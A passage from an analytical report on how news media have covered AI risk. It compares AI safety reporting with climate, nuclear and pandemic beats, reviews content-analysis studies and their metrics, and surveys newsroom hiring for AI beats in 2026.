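Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier researchers who thought that reporters quote both sides instead of checking who is right because they lack the time or expertise to check. Boykoff (2007), which extended the analysis to television and to 2004, adds that journalists' taste for personalities, drama and novelty also encourages them to present both sides.

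The first explanation suggests that specialists would do better. However, the 2004 study did not compare specialists with general reporters, and its conclusion lists journalists' background and training as a topic for later research. All four papers in the sample could afford specialists, yet most of the articles were still balanced.

The problem seems to have faded. McAllister and colleagues (2021) coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in five countries and judged that 90% represented the science accurately. Some conservative papers did noticeably worse. Scientific agreement had become much harder to dispute by then, so better reporting habits may explain only part of the improvement.

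Reporters cannot directly apply the lesson to AI. Climate journalists had a large body of measurements and an official panel whose conclusions grew firmer with each report. AI researchers disagree deeply about the chance of catastrophe, so an article that gives real space to both worried and unworried experts may be accurate. A reporter who has learned to distrust balance could make the opposite mistake and present one camp's view as settled.

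Inkstain's distinction is more useful here. What a model did in a test is a matter of evidence, and a company's denial does not deserve the same weight as a published result that other researchers have repeated. Informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Whether a government should license frontier labs is a political choice. A single article could easily raise all three questions, and the reporter would need to handle each differently.

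### The New York Times environment desk

In 2009 The New York Times gave the environment its own desk. By 2013 the desk had seven reporters and two editors, and its work included a ten-part series on rising temperatures that won a major environmental journalism award. A few months before Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in 2012, one of the desk's reporters wrote that the city was preparing too slowly for rising seas. The desk did well on the staff, editor and output tests for a standing beat.

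In January 2013 the New York Times closed its environment desk. Dean Baquet, then a managing editor, told Inside Climate News that this was "purely a structural matter" (*New York Times Dismantles Its Environment Desk*). He said editors had seen the environment as a separate subject when the paper created the desk, but its stories were now partly about business, the economy or local government, and reporters on those desks should write them. Nobody was expected to lose a job. Another senior editor, Glenn Kramon, said the Times would cover climate change as aggressively as before.

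Dan Fagin, who runs a science journalism programme at New York University, found it hard to imagine the New York Times covering the environment as intensely without editors who worked only on that subject. Andrew Revkin, who wrote an environment blog for the Times, thought that a separate desk made a "ghetto" for the subject and its reporters, according to KSJ Tracker's *New York Times dismantles environment desk, eliminates position of environment editor* (2013). But he considered it a mistake to abolish the environment editor, because somebody had to track, coordinate and check the coverage.

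The paper's public editor, Margaret Sullivan, whose job was to examine its journalism on behalf of readers, later looked at what had happened to its climate coverage. ThinkProgress's *Climate coverage drops at the New York Times* reported that the Times published 362 print articles prominently featuring climate change between April and September 2012 and 247 in the same months of 2013, a fall of about a third. Grist's *Confirmed climate coverage fell after New York Times killed environment desk* gives the same proportion. Front-page stories mainly about climate change fell from nine to three.

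Few other newsrooms have provided such a clear before-and-after comparison of a desk's effect on coverage, though this one covers only one newspaper and two half-years. The starting point was also unusually high, since in 2012 the Times had increased its climate coverage more than any other of the five largest American dailies, and some decline might have followed anyway. But the senior editors had said publicly that coverage would not suffer, and the reporters had stayed at the paper. The loss of the desk's editors plausibly explains at least part of the fall.

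The Times reversed course. Talking Points Memo's *New York Times Pushes Increased Climate Change Coverage* describes Sullivan welcoming several new hires and a "renewed" commitment, and in 2017 the Times set up a climate desk. The beat had failed the test of continuity and then recovered, which anyone looking only at 2013 or only at 2017 would have missed.

Despite these swings, climate coverage grew a great deal over the longer term. The four newspapers that Boykoff and Boykoff searched together published about 236 articles a year from 1988 to 2002. The Times alone published more than that in six months of 2013, a bad year for its climate coverage. The two counts used different search terms and rules for inclusion, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large. Some long slumps interrupted the growth, including a three-year fall in worldwide coverage up to 2012. In January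 2013 the five leading American papers had only about a dozen environment reporters left, according to Inside Climate News' *About a Dozen Environment Reporters Left at Top 5 U.S. Papers*.

To make climate coverage less dependent on individual newsrooms, CJR and The Nation, a left-leaning magazine, later founded Covering Climate Now, a collaboration among news organisations around the world. CBS News joined early, but in October 2025 four of the six people on its climate team lost their jobs, as Roth reported in *CBS News Just Gutted Its Climate Team* (2025). Four months later the Post dismissed about 14 of its climate staff and kept five or six, although Murray had just named climate as one of the subjects the paper would concentrate on. An editor's public commitment to a beat is apparently weak evidence that the beat will still be funded in the next budget.

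### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest match to existential risk from AI, because the worst outcome has never occurred and would leave few people to report it. Nuclear war has had one specialist publication since 1945, when former members of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago.

Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of a man-made catastrophe as a number of minutes to midnight. A board of scientists and security experts now decides the setting each year. The Clock gives editors a news peg for a risk that may have produced no event. In January 2023 the board moved it to ninety seconds to midnight, then the closest ever, largely because of the war in Ukraine. However, a story about the Clock can be very thin, because the setting doesn't correspond to a quantity anyone could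 check, and a reporter can announce it without explaining anything about nuclear weapons.

During the Cold War, arms talks, summits, missile deployments and mass protests gave journalists better reasons to write about nuclear war than the Doomsday Clock did. Defence and diplomatic correspondents covered much of it. In 1991, the Soviet Union collapsed and the Clock went back to 17 minutes to midnight, its safest setting. General newsrooms then had fewer occasions to write about the subject, although the United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads. Coverage had depended more on the rivalry between governments than on the weapons. The risk had also fallen, so some of the decline in coverage was reasonable.

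The Bulletin survived partly by broadening its coverage. Its editor, John Mecklin, told CJR that by 2020 it was devoting about 40% of its attention to nuclear matters and 40% to climate change. It treated other "disruptive technologies", including AI, as things that could make both dangers worse. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin said that experts differed significantly on whether and how soon machine superintelligence would arrive, and that members of the Clock's board had discussed those differences.

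CJR's interviewer also noted that some people criticise AI executives for sounding the alarm about systems they are building, and that the Bulletin's founders had themselves helped to build the bomb. Mecklin replied that the publication had always offered conflicting views. Another difference matters to a reporter assessing motives, which is that AI companies have products and investors, while the scientists of 1945 were not selling bombs to the public.

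The Bulletin shows that a small publication can keep specialists writing about an unprecedented catastrophe through long periods of public indifference. Newspapers and broadcasters could call on its writers when the danger returned to the news. This falls well short of a standing beat in a general newsroom, but it would have cost much less.

### Pandemics

Specialist reporters had published detailed warnings about pandemics long before 2020. Laurie Garrett, a health and science reporter at the New York newspaper Newsday, published *The Coming Plague* in 1994 and later won a Pulitzer Prize for covering the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. In 2018 Ed Yong wrote a long article in The Atlantic concluding that the United States was largely unprepared for the next plague. Neither reporter could say when the next pandemic would come.

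These publications were well known, yet governments were still badly unprepared when Covid-19 arrived. Coverage can inform people about a risk without causing anyone to spend money on it. The pandemic is a strong reason to doubt that publicity would lead fairly directly to precautions, though supporters of an AI safety beat sometimes write as if it would.

Newspapers already had health reporters in January 2020, though few had hired them with a pandemic in mind. They covered hospitals, new medicines, insurance and winter flu, subjects that matter to readers every week, and health agencies and medical journals published on a regular schedule. This routine news gave newspapers a reason to employ health reporters between rare catastrophes. When a new virus appeared, these reporters already had epidemiologists' telephone numbers and knew how a clinical trial worked.

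That arrangement did not guarantee the jobs afterwards. In its February 2026 cuts, the Post dismissed nine of the 14 reporters on its health team, even though Murray had also listed health and medicine as priorities. The Post is only one newspaper, in deep financial trouble, and other health desks may have done better. But its cuts suggest that a recent catastrophe is not enough to protect the jobs of the reporters who cover it.

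### How AI safety compares

The entries below are rough judgements about conditions in late 2026, drawn mainly from American and British experience.

| | Foreign policy | Climate change | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official sources** | Many, but US briefings have shrunk | Scientific panels and weather agencies | Few and secretive | Health agencies, hospitals | Few agencies; companies hold most of the information |
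| **Regular events** | Daily | Summits, heatwaves, temperature records | Arms talks, missile tests, the Clock | Seasonal flu, occasional outbreaks | Model releases, incidents, hearings |
| **Visible harm** | Constant | Growing | None from nuclear war since 1945 | Enormous but rare | Scams and cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |
| **Expert agreement** | Low on policy | High on causes, lower on policy | High on the damage, low on the odds | High that more will come, low on when | Higher on misuse, low on catastrophe |
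| **Paying audience** | Businesses and investors | Uncertain | Very small | Large for everyday health news | Large for AI business news, uncertain for safety |

AI safety gives reporters more regular events to cover than nuclear war does, and about as many as climate change. Its greatest weakness as a beat seems to be its official sources. A climate reporter who distrusts an oil company can get temperature records from a public agency, but an AI reporter who distrusts a lab's test results often has no independent record to check them against. Because there is little agreement about the risk of catastrophe, it is also harder for an editor to tell when a reporter has made a mistake.

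Pandemic reporting offers the most practical precedent. An AI reporter who covers products, jobs and lawsuits in most weeks, with enough time to follow safety testing, would be easier to fund than one who covers only the risk of human extinction. But the everyday stories could take up all of the reporter's time. The Times's experience in 2013 suggests making one editor responsible for the whole subject as a precaution, even if the reporters sit on several desks. This is close to what Revkin recommended.

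The four cases differ in nearly all of the five conditions, so they cannot show which condition matters most. Much of the evidence also comes from a few large American newspapers, and some of it comes from a single decision at the Post, which cut its foreign, climate and health staff in one week. The Post also closed its sports department and books section, so the cuts are better evidence about its finances than about any of those subjects.

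These four subjects were also chosen for comparison because newsrooms did cover them, at least for a while. A fairer test would include dangers that never got a beat, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Asteroids have official sources, a good deal of expert agreement and a public that likes films about them, but newspapers generally leave them to the science reporter. An editor could reasonably compare catastrophic AI risk to either climate change or asteroids, depending largely on how likely the editor thinks the catastrophe is.

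## What content analyses show about past coverage of AI risk

An editor deciding whether AI safety needs its own reporter would want to know how much coverage it already gets. Critics remember 2023 as a year of doomsday headlines, while Hashim complained that newsrooms hardly took powerful AI seriously. Researchers can partly check both claims by measuring the amount of coverage. Most of them have measured coverage of AI in general, though, so the figures on catastrophic risk come from small parts of larger studies.

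### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns a collection of articles into numbers. Researchers choose a sample, write a codebook of questions to ask about every article, and train people called coders to answer them. The questions might include whom the article quotes and whether it mentions job losses.

The choice of sample determines much of what a content analysis finds. A search of three newspapers' archives finds different stories from a search of free websites. Researchers also have to decide whether an article must be about AI or only mention it. If they require AI in the headline or first paragraph, they will miss a defence story with a long passage on autonomous weapons further down.

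Several coders then read some of the same articles, so that the researchers can check whether they agree. A simple percentage is misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose two coders each find human extinction in five articles out of 100, but not the same five. They agree about 90 of the articles without ever agreeing on a case of what they were looking for. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

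α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they are guessing. In the example, the coders disagree on about 10% of the articles and would disagree on about 9.5% by chance alone, so alpha is slightly below zero. Researchers usually want at least 0.80. A high alpha means the coders applied the codebook consistently, but the codebook may still contain the wrong questions.

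Nobody can read tens of thousands of articles this way, so some teams now use a language model as the coder. People code a few hundred items, the model codes the same ones, and the researchers compare the results. Precision is the share of the items the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging there that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

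F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A mediocre model may be good enough to estimate how common a subject is, but much too unreliable for studying what the articles say. If 100 articles in a large collection discuss extinction, a model with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65 finds 70 of them and wrongly adds about 38 others. Its total of 108 is close to the right number, even though more than a third of the articles it counted don't discuss extinction.

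### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined a year of coverage that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared. They searched a newspaper database for articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and kept those that had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. This left 208 articles, 100 of them from the Journal. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, and intercoder agreement (alpha) generally exceeded 0.80.

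The newspapers mostly treated AI as an ordinary technology that had faults. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, and only five articles were entirely about the future. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass unemployment. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as hype.

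One exception was a Post writer who worried in 2022 that humans "might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". About 9% of the articles mentioned unforeseen risks or AI as a runaway train, the codebook's closest category to loss of control. But the Post also printed an appeal from AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell for journalists to stop being dazzled by "seemingly magical AI systems" and hold companies to account instead.

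Hashim's complaint about neglect looks fair for these newspapers in this year. However, the number of articles with AI as a main subject had peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until 2023, so the sample cannot show how the newspapers covered AI risk after chatbots became a popular topic.

Across all three newspapers, 46% of articles leaned towards benefits and 37% towards costs. The share leaning towards benefits was 58% in the Journal but only 29% in the Post.

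Vicsek and colleagues found the largest differences when they sorted the articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who had helped develop the product as having a stake.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
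| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The table doesn't show that adding an independent source makes a story more critical, because the subject could determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters will naturally call the company for a cheerful story about a product launch and a lawyer for an investigation of a wrongful arrest. The last group is also small (12% of 41 is five articles) and includes stories that cited nobody, such as opinion pieces.

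Coverage also seems to depend on the writer. In 21% of the articles that cited only people with a stake, costs still dominated. The share was 38% in the Times and 7% in the Journal. A close reading showed that the journalists had supplied the criticism in these articles themselves. A reporter who knows the subject can apparently question a company's claims in print without citing an outside critic, though some editors would call that opinion.

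### The surge after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage from the six months after. The sample contains 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. It excludes sites that require a subscription, such as The New York Times and The Washington Post.

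The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the figures in the body show a smaller one, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little over six times as many. The articles came from Google, which may favour recent ones, so the search engine could account for some of the increase.

To find out what the articles said about danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the kind of situation each sentence describes. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speakers. The researchers selected the labels related to risk, deception, weapons and crime, and found at least one of them in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8% afterwards.

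That change in the share is modest, and part of it may only reflect longer discussions of AI. The later articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), so they had more sentences in which a danger label could appear. But danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which longer discussions would not explain.

Readers would have noticed the volume of articles much more than the share that used language of danger. Multiplying volume by share gives about 50 articles a month with such language before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. Someone who remembers many alarming stories in early 2023 could be right, even though more than half of the articles contained no such language.

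Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences that carried danger labels, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what might go wrong also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

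This is reasonable evidence that journalists write about AI risk in terms too loose to check. It does not show that specialists would be more precise, because the researchers did not separate articles by author. The researchers also looked only at sentences that mentioned AI by name, and a sentence may be vague when the paragraph around it is not.

Other researchers have studied the underlying story in the coverage instead of counting labels. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch daily de Volkskrant and the Brazilian daily Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three papers presented AI as certain to arrive but uncertain in its effects, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over its direction. They call this a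 "technological drama". The papers all commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

Magalhães and Smit reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. But Magalhães says this "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook", because treating AI as inevitable suited the big technology companies. He thinks the papers should have given more space to people who want to resist how those companies develop and release AI. Bennett's indexing rule predicts the same omission. A close reading like this can reveal themes that researchers didn't plan to code for, but it doesn't measure how often subscribers would have seen them.

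### How much of it concerned safety

The largest counts of AI harms in the news come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they analysed English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

The researchers searched a large news database for 40 terms, some of them rather loose, such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system". After removing press release services and other unwanted sites, they had 178,172 links. They could download only 17.5% of the articles, mainly because the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that described an effect of AI and to summarise the harmful effects in each. This left 12,385 articles reporting at least one harm, almost two-thirds of them American.

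GPT-4o sorted the summarised harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its F1 score was 0.90 on 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand. An article with several harms could count in several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of US articles reporting harm | Some of what it includes |
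|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | Job losses, concentrated power, reckless competition between AI developers, weak regulation, energy use |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | Scams, cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda, cheating at school |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Biased decisions, hateful or dangerous content |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20% | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous abilities, unreliable or unexplained results |
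| Misinformation | 20% | False answers, loss of a shared reality |
| Privacy and security | 14% | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Overreliance, people handing important decisions to AI |

Among articles that reported a harm, the system safety category accounted for 20.0% of the American ones, 21.4% of the Israeli ones and 14.4% of the Australian ones. Its share of all coverage was smaller. Across the six countries, about 2,400 articles fell into this category, under 8% of everything the researchers downloaded.

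The category is also very broad, covering both a chatbot that fails at arithmetic and an AI system that escapes human control. Yet it excludes much of what an AI safety reporter would cover. The catalogue puts AI-assisted cyberattacks under misuse, labs that cut testing to beat a rival under competition (a socioeconomic problem), and people gradually handing decisions to machines under human-computer interaction. So 20% overestimates coverage of losing control of AI and underestimates AI safety coverage as a whole.

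American outlets with different politics also covered different concerns under "AI safety". Allaham and colleagues grouped the outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Left-leaning outlets tended to report that AI systems were not capable or robust enough, for example that ChatGPT relied on crude guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI powerful enough to cause mass harm, wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation. Two newspapers could therefore devote the same share of their coverage to "AI safety" while reporting on very different problems.

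The researchers supported this contrast with examples rather than a count, so its size is unknown. The right-leaning group was also small, at about 6% of the American articles, and included opinionated sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters.

In an earlier preprint, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team tried to measure existential risk separately. The category covered threats to humanity's survival, loss of control leading to war, and AI systems working against human interests. It appeared in 7.24% of 16,312 articles reporting harms, from 27 countries over the same period. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%. Existential risk was more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%).

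The most direct estimate of how often the press raised the possibility of catastrophe is nearly 1,200 articles, or just under 3% of the 42,853 that the team downloaded. Although this is a small share of AI coverage, it is still a large number of articles about a hypothetical event.

The number is also not very reliable. The two people who coded the trial sample agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97, but GPT-4o's average F1 score across the categories was only 0.60. The researchers kept the six categories on which its recall was at least 0.70, including existential risk. In the later study they used broader categories, and GPT-4o did far better. Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, which may partly explain why the later study is more reliable but less informative about extinction.

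GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of harms, so the count does not show how an article treated the idea. A long investigation and an article with a passing remark by an executive each count once. An article that raised extinction mainly to mock it might also have counted. The "few" articles that Vicsek and colleagues found and this 7% should not be read as a trend, partly because Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to ignore any harm that the article itself called unlikely. Their sample also included every kind of article about AI, while the 7% is a share only of those reporting harm.

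Over nearly three years that included all of 2023, articles that discussed what AI might do wrong were about seven times as likely to mention societal risks as existential ones. Like the other findings in this section, this does not suggest that the press was obsessed with doom. But article counts treat a TIME cover about the end of humanity the same as a paragraph on an inside page. A few prominent stories may have shaped public memory of 2023 more than thousands of articles about copyright and jobs.

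### Who gets quoted

In *An industry-led debate*, published in 2018 by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that business voices dominated British coverage of AI, and they called for a wider range of voices. Right-leaning papers emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. The study came out before ChatGPT and before most of today's frontier labs were well known, but later researchers still test their findings against it.

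Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies and found that most described a strong rise in AI coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Ryazanov and colleagues summarise a study by Brennen and colleagues of the academic experts in 30 years of American and British coverage. The ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media attention, and women made up only 6% of the experts.

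More recent work complicates the idea that business leads the debate. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examines coverage in one quality paper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The articles ran from November 2020 to November 2022, ending just before ChatGPT's release. Eleven coders identified each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles and recorded who offered it.

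Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Civil society groups and ordinary citizens were the most inclined to see AI as an apocalyptic threat, while politicians and business people were the most euphoric about it.

When Zai and colleagues ran the same articles through an automated analysis, politicians came first with 32.8% and journalists fell to 14.6%. The program counted named people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were giving a view. It therefore counted a minister who opened a data centre, but usually missed reporters' own views because reporters rarely name themselves. The program also found mainly unfavourable views about AI's practical effects, whereas coders found mainly favourable ones.

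This matters for the rest of the evidence because nearly all the large studies rely on automated methods, and the hand coders were almost certainly more accurate about who was speaking. Programs have improved since then, and GPT-4o handles context much better than this one did, but a finding about quoted sources still deserves more confidence if people have read at least some of the articles.

The earlier sample of American papers suggests that coverage varies with the sources cited. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 a politician or government body, and only eight an activist. Costs outweighed benefits in 30% of the articles with company sources, 63% of those with government sources and seven of the eight with activists. The figure was 56% for articles citing former employees, who included Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute over AI ethics. Former employees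 may help balance company sources for reporters who need to know what happens inside labs, though people who leave after a quarrel have their own reasons to be critical.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Scholarly studies take a long time to appear. Vicsek and colleagues' 2026 study analyzed articles that were already three and a half years old, and the large GPT-4o studies cover nothing after October 2024. One exception is Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), which hand-coded 498 Danish articles and found that 47% were positive. However, it covers AI in companies and hardly touches on safety.

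The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes have taken a growing share of the coverage, some have declined, and others come and go.

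Total coverage of AI incidents was growing, but so was AI coverage overall. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a January 2026 conference talk on the same monitor, described the share as stable. The two may differ because they cover different periods or count differently. Either way, coverage of incidents was not growing faster than coverage of AI in general. The monitor cannot show whether AI was causing more harm, because its data on harms come from the news.

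The main source for the first half of 2026 is CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for communications departments and whose reports include advice on protecting a client's reputation. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) gives CARMA's results for 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June. Sanchis provides no figures on coder agreement, and some of the numbers conflict. For instance, chief executives are almost half of all commentators in the summary but 30% in the chart. The results are useful because there is little other data for this period, but they deserve less trust than the academic studies.

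According to Sanchis, positive articles fell from 57% of AI coverage in 2025 to 47% in early 2026, and negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Some of the change may be due to a different sample, since CARMA covered 37 markets in 2025 and 45 in 2026. But a shift toward negative coverage is plausible, given the lawsuits, layoffs and arguments over military AI in those months.

The leading risk in CARMA's 2025 data was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, but in early 2026 cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. CARMA also tracked 16 recurring storylines about AI, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control". Neither was among the top four in early 2026, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries. If these figures are roughly right, coverage was moving away from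 loss of control shortly before the surge of extinction warnings in September 2026. None of these counts includes that surge.

Safety research made up only 3% of coverage of how to govern AI, the same as in 2025, compared with 32% for ethics, 22% for regulation and 17% for audits and testing. This fits the prediction from news values that a new method for monitoring AI systems would be hard to get into the news.

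Anthropic's share of coverage suggests that conflict with a powerful institution can bring AI safety into the news when years of safety messages have not. Although Anthropic had long promoted itself as the cautious lab, it received only 4% of company coverage in 2025, against 22% for OpenAI, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). Its share jumped to 17% in early 2026, which Sanchis attributes to its public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. The conflict also gave the company and its chief executive a much larger part in defining what AI safety means.

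Company leaders remained the most prominent commentators. Chief executives made up 30% and other senior executives 25%, compared with 22% for regulators, 14% for academics and 3% for charities and think tanks. This is roughly the mix we would expect if reporters index the debate to the people with power over AI. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. They trusted academics most on AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted. Nearly half said they trusted journalists.

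Forty per cent of those respondents called AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight a serious risk, placing it fifth of eight risks, behind cybercrime, misinformation, job losses and loss of privacy. It was also fifth in CARMA's ranking of the same eight risks in the news, with 13%. The percentages are not comparable, because respondents could choose as many risks as they liked, but the similar ranking does not suggest that the public was much more or less worried about control than the press was.

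### Accuracy and bylines

McAllister and colleagues measured the accuracy of climate coverage, but none of these AI studies did the same for articles about AI. Coders could not mark forecasts of catastrophe right or wrong, but they could check other claims, such as whether a reporter described a safety test correctly, including whether the researchers had set up the dangerous behaviour on purpose. Without such a study, it is unclear whether an increase in AI risk coverage leaves readers better informed or more misinformed.

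Information about who wrote the stories is nearly as scarce. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Nguyen and Hekman found that a small group of journalists wrote a disproportionate share of AI news in four American and British outlets. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their 11-year sample. So some newsrooms had something like an AI specialist well before ChatGPT, although the number of articles doesn't show how much time that person had to cover safety.

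Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for the years when coverage grew fastest. Ryazanov and colleagues left authors' names out of their data, so readers cannot tell from it whether the extra 700 articles a month came from experienced AI reporters or from people writing about the subject for the first time.

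## How newsrooms assign and pay for AI reporting

Few content analyses record who wrote the articles, but news organisations announce many of their hires and advertise their vacancies. In the second half of 2026 they were competing hard for reporters who could cover AI companies. Most of the jobs they described focused on business, products and political influence, with safety to be covered only incidentally.

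### TIME's AI team

TIME (2026) published a staff memo of 31 August that described its team in unusual detail. In it, Sam Jacobs, the editor in chief, and Alex Altman, the executive editor, announced two hires and a transfer. Naomi Nix, who had covered Meta for The Washington Post, had just started in Washington, where she would report on policy, regulation and the technology industry's political influence. Manisha Ganguly, an investigative reporter at The Guardian who had used publicly available material to expose war crimes, would start in London in November and cover AI and national security. Harry Booth would move from London to San Francisco in January 2027 to cover startups, frontier labs and the companies that run the largest data centres.

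Two correspondents already had the AI beat, Billy Perrigo in London and Andrew Chow in Washington. All five work with one senior editor, Dayana Sarkisova, on what is a big team for a magazine. Charlie Campbell also covers AI from Asia but reports to a different editor.

Jacobs and Altman promised careful scrutiny of AI's "promise and perils", but they assigned nobody to cover safety. Under the jobs they described, Booth would cover a lab's test results, Nix a licensing bill and Ganguly an AI-assisted weapon. That division is sensible as long as Sarkisova also looks out for stories that fit none of those jobs, such as a university team's discovery that a popular method for monitoring AI systems has stopped working.

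TIME also planned to relaunch its AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, and to publish it five days a week before the end of 2026. A daily newsletter would give the team a reason to write between major events, even when no lab had released anything. But Nix and Ganguly were both expected to contribute while also producing features and investigations, and the quickest way to fill a newsletter is to summarise other people's reporting.

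In the memo, TIME also says it intends to hold its first AI leadership forum in Washington in 2027, after AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco this year. A few days before the memo, it had published its annual list of influential people in AI and a cover story based on what the editors called "unprecedented access" to OpenAI. TIME therefore wants the same executives for its interviews, its list and its conferences. If a reporter embarrasses a lab, the magazine could lose conference guests as well as interviews, though this doesn't prove that its coverage is soft.

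### Who else was hiring

The Wall Street Journal advertised in September for an editor in San Francisco to lead a team covering AI labs and the venture capital firms that fund them. *WSJ seeks an AI and VC editor* (Roush, 2026), on the business journalism site Talking Biz News, reproduced the notice. The Journal wanted its reporters to dominate news on "products, personalities, deal flow, and strategic turning points". It also wanted investigations and accountability projects, which could include safety, though the notice did not list safety as a duty.

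According to *Reuters seeks a tech correspondent in San Francisco* (Roush, 2026), Reuters wanted someone with ten years' experience who could break news about AI for both a financial audience and the general public. Applicants had to show that they could produce high-impact business stories, but the ability to explain technical advances was only a preferred qualification.

The New York Times has gone further and assigned reporters to individual companies. In October it hired Cory Weinberg to cover Anthropic and Grace Kay to cover Elon Musk's AI work, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team*. Both came from The Information, a technology business publication. Three weeks earlier, The Information was advertising for a reporter to cover OpenAI, as Roush (2026) reported in *The Information seeks an OpenAI reporter*.

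A reporter who covers one lab can get to know its staff, read all its system cards and notice when it quietly changes a safety commitment. But the reporter depends on the employees of a single company, so losing their trust would badly hurt the coverage. Reporters who each cover one lab can also miss similar changes at different labs. If Anthropic and Musk's company both shortened their testing in the same month, each reporter might notice only one of the changes unless an editor compared their work.

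The Financial Times promoted its AI editor, Madhumita Murgia, in November to oversee its technology and AI news worldwide, according to *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (Roush, 2026). The change may benefit AI coverage by putting a specialist in a more senior job. Unless the FT appoints another AI editor, it may also leave the subject without an editor who focuses almost entirely on it.

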